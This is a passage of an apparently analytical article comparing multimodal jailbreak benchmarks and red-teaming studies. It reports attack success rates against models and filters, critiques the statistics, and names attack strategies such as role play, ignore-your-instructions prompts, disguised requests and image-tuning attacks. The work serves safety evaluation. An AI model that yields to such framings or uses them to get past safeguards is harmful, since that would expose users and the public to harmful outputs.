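A developer with a specific question would do better to use the 1,500 cases to answer it. Crossing two framings with two channels would put 375 cases in each cell and reduce the margin of error on the interaction to about 10 points.

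### Benchmarks built for breadth

Other builders have put similar or greater resources into variety. *OmniSafeBench-MM* covers 50 risk categories, 13 published attacks and 15 defences. MMJailBench includes no defences, so it can't show whether a filter would stop its attacks. OmniSafeBench-MM shows that a filter's success depends on the attack. The table gives attack success on GPT-4o with two of the defences: CIDER, which checks the input, and MLLM-Protector, which checks the answer.

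| Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack that distracts the model | Attack that disguises the request |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.0% | 56.6% |
| CIDER | 3.2% | 55.5% |
| MLLM-Protector | 14.9% | 0.3% |

CIDER nearly stops the first attack and barely affects the second, while MLLM-Protector does the reverse. A developer who tested either filter against only one attack would badly misjudge it. But each attack combines wording, an image and a delivery channel, so readers can't tell from the table which of these CIDER detects or misses. The table also doesn't include refusal rates for harmless requests.

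*MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last problem by measuring how much defences impair a model's performance on normal tasks. It is smaller, with six attacks, four defences and six models by OmniSafeBench-MM's count, and it also compares whole attack methods.

Small grids also cover topics poorly. *USB* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) crosses 61 risk categories with four combinations of risky or safe image and risky or safe text, giving 244 cells. Zheng and colleagues pooled 13 public benchmarks and found that only 59.8% of the cells had more than 20 usable samples. MM-SafetyBench alone covered 10.7%. They then generated new cases to raise coverage to 98.3%. MMJailBench has 18 harm scenarios, and all its instructions are openly harmful, so it largely or wholly omits three of the four image-text combinations or does not separate them.

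 Requests with harmless wording are missing altogether, although they are the ones that USB's results suggest models handle worst.

| Attack success, GPT-4o, public-safety risks in USB | Risky text | Safe text |
|---|---|---|
| Risky image | 13% | 53% |
| Safe image | 12% | 74% |

The four cells of this apparent 2×2 experiment contain different requests, so the 62-point gap between the two safe-image cells doesn't measure the effect of changing the text. The benchmarks also selected cases in opposite ways. Zheng and colleagues kept a case only if it succeeded against at least one of ten models, and they had other models rewrite cases that failed. ViSafe-Eval kept requests that most models refused. Neither filter is wrong, but they make the two benchmarks' absolute rates barely comparable.

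USB also has a hard version with the 15 most successful cases from each cell. Average attack success across ten models rises from 53% to 73%. Some rise was inevitable because Zheng and colleagues chose the cases by success rate.

Lingua-SafetyBench comes closer to a factorial design. It has 10,044 items, each in ten languages, for a total of 100,440 pairs, so language is fully crossed with the items. Each image that carries the risk also comes in three versions: a picture, the same idea in writing, and both together. Average attack success is 21% for the picture, 35% for the writing and 40% for both, although writing also makes the request more explicit.

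An English-only grid can miss higher attack success rates in some other languages. When the text carried the risk, attacks on the Qwen3-VL models succeeded 24% of the time in English and Chinese and 36% in the other eight languages. The gap was only 2.5 points for the older Qwen2-VL models.

Comparisons between the text-risk and image-risk halves are much weaker, because the halves contain different items from different sources. On average, attacks in the eight other languages succeed more often than those in English and Chinese in the text-risk half, and less often in the image-risk half. This could be a real interaction between language and modality, or translation could have degraded one set of items more than the other.

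Scoring errors may also explain part of the gap between languages. The average success rate is 37.5% in English and 44.0% in Finnish, but the judge, GPT-5, agreed with human labels on 95.8% of English responses and 91.4% of Finnish ones. A low success rate doesn't always mean that models are safer in that language. The builders suspect that the Norwegian rate is low because models follow Norwegian instructions poorly.

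### People who write their own attacks

*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* also gave up the grid's uniformity, in its case by letting people write the attacks. Twenty-six experienced red teamers, whose job is to provoke harmful answers, wrote 363 prompts with images and a text-only equivalent of each. They chose the pictures, the wording and one of several attack strategies, which had to be the same for both prompts in a pair. Four models answered all 726 prompts. Seventeen people then gave the 2,904 responses a total of 47,408 harm ratings, without knowing which model or kind of prompt had produced each response.

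The study fitted a mixed-effects logistic model with terms for the model tested, the modality, their interaction, the attack strategy, the type of harm and the way the prompt combined text with an image, plus random intercepts for each prompt and rater. The intercept variance was 3.67 for prompts and 0.43 for raters. A difference of one standard deviation between prompts therefore changes the odds of a harmful rating about sevenfold, while the same difference between raters changes them by a factor of 1.9. A team that can afford more prompts or more raters, but not both, will generally benefit more from adding prompts.

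The study reports that text-only prompts were more successful overall, with a coefficient of 2.39 log-odds. But GPT-4o is the reference model and the regression includes interactions, so 2.39 is the effect for GPT-4o alone. For any other model, the interaction has to be added:

| Model | Attack success with image | Attack success, text only | Text-only effect in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
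| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | 2.39 | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | 2.39 − 1.23 = 1.16 | 3.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | 2.39 − 2.21 = 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | 2.39 − 3.39 = −1.00 | 0.4 |

The average over the four models is 0.68, which multiplies the odds by about 2 instead of 11. For Qwen VL Plus, images make attacks more successful. The study's own estimates for each model and modality match these sums.

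The published standard error of 0.07 for the GPT-4o effect is probably too small. If the two prompts in a pair had separate intercepts, variation between prompts alone would produce a standard error of at least 0.14. The two prompts in each pair must therefore share an intercept, and the regression assumes that removing the image shifts every pair equally. The regression also treats about 16 ratings of one response as separate evidence about the model.

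A cruder check, which counts each prompt once, gives 95% margins of roughly 4 to 7 points on the differences in the table. The differences for GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus are still clear, and so is the smaller one for Claude Sonnet 3.5. The 3-point difference for Pixtral 12B could easily be due to chance, although the study reports it as significant.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of an image. In one pair, the text-only prompt names a person, while the other prompt shows that person in a photograph. A model that declines to identify people from photographs would look safer with images for that reason alone.

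Letting red teamers choose their own strategies makes these prompts more realistic, but it also confounds comparisons between strategies. The regression estimates a 29% probability of success for role play and 5% for telling the model to ignore its instructions. Red teamers used role play in 254 prompts and the ignore-instructions strategy in 82, and they may have matched each strategy to requests that suited it. Wang and colleagues' grid prevents this by combining every intent with every template, but the resulting prompts are less realistic because no person selected the combinations as likely to work.

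### Realism as a choice of weights

A common objection to factorial benchmarks is that real requests don't arrive in equal numbers from every cell. This is partly a problem of averaging, which is easy to fix. On Gemma 3 12B, the six framing rates in MMJailBench average 67.8% if each has a weight of one sixth. Suppose instead that half of all requests use the system-role framing, which succeeds 18.9% of the time, and the other five framings share the rest equally. Their average is 77.5%, so the overall rate becomes

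½ × 18.9% + ½ × 77.5% = 48.2%

No response has changed, but the headline figure is almost 20 points lower. Different weights can also reverse the ranking of two models:

| Weights on the framings | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-VL-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 67.8% | 62.4% |
| Half on the system role | 48.2% | 53.5% |
| Half on the story | 79.8% | 70.6% |

Gemma 3 12B looks less safe when conditions are weighted equally, but safer when more than about a third of requests use the system role. Which model is safer therefore depends on who will use it and how.

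Conjoint researchers face the same choice of weights when they fix the distribution of profiles. One advantage of a grid over a fixed collection of prompts is that a company could estimate weights from its own traffic and apply them to the benchmark's rates, but it would need rates for combinations of levels. If users mostly type their stories but photograph their documents, weighting framing and channel separately would give the wrong overall rate whenever the two interact. Wang and colleagues' published tables give each model's rates for one factor at a time, so readers can't yet reweight combinations.

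Weights also deal with implausible cells. Full crossing produces requests that hardly anyone would send, such as a request for a short story about a bathroom cleaner, sent with an official authorization document. An estimate for ordinary users can give such cells a weight close to zero, but the benchmark should keep them because an attacker doesn't care whether a combination is natural.

### What weights can't repair

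Reweighting assumes that the rate measured in each cell also holds in real use. Evidence on the equivalent assumption in conjoint experiments is mixed. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) finds that effects in these experiments can be larger than in real life and can differ in direction and relative importance. *Newsalyze* (2021), which used a conjoint design to test ways of revealing bias in news articles to readers, cites earlier work that found the usual choice tasks a good match for real behaviour. Both papers concern people, so they give reason to check the assumption for models but don't show that it fails.

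MMJailBench's generated pictures may not represent the photographs users send. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the 16 models tested, wrote the image descriptions, and Wang and colleagues filtered the pictures for relevance, quality and readability. Users' photographs are often dark, cropped or out of focus. Image quality can affect results, since blurring unrelated photographs raised attack success on Gemma-3-4B by 14 points in Chen and colleagues' tests. Broader benchmarks have the same problem, as more than 60% of USB's cases are synthetic. A small test could replace the generated pictures with real photographs for a few dozen intents and compare attack success rates.

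Factorial benchmarks also leave out the effect of earlier turns in a conversation. Conjoint analysis assumes that one task doesn't affect the next, so a benchmark starts a new conversation for every case. In real use, a user can establish a harmless story before introducing the harmful request, or ask again after a refusal. The number of turns is difficult to add as a factor because the second message normally depends on the model's first answer, so two models would no longer receive the same input.

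Attackers who adapt are the hardest case, because they switch to whatever framing works instead of sampling framings with fixed weights. MMJailBench's published rates give bounds for a simple version, in which an attacker takes one intent, picture and channel and tries all six templates on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chance that at least one template succeeds is at least 32%, the rate of the most successful template, and at most 53%, the sum of the six rates. The average rate of 9% greatly understates that risk. Wang and colleagues could calculate the exact figure from their existing responses, although the judge's false alarms would add up over the six attempts.

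An attacker who rewrites the request after each refusal isn't limited to six templates, and one with access to a model's internals can tune an image against that model. OmniSafeBench-MM includes five of these image-tuning attacks, which succeeded on MiniGPT-4 between 15% and 63% of the time. A fixed set of images can't represent them, because the attacker makes each image for the model under attack.
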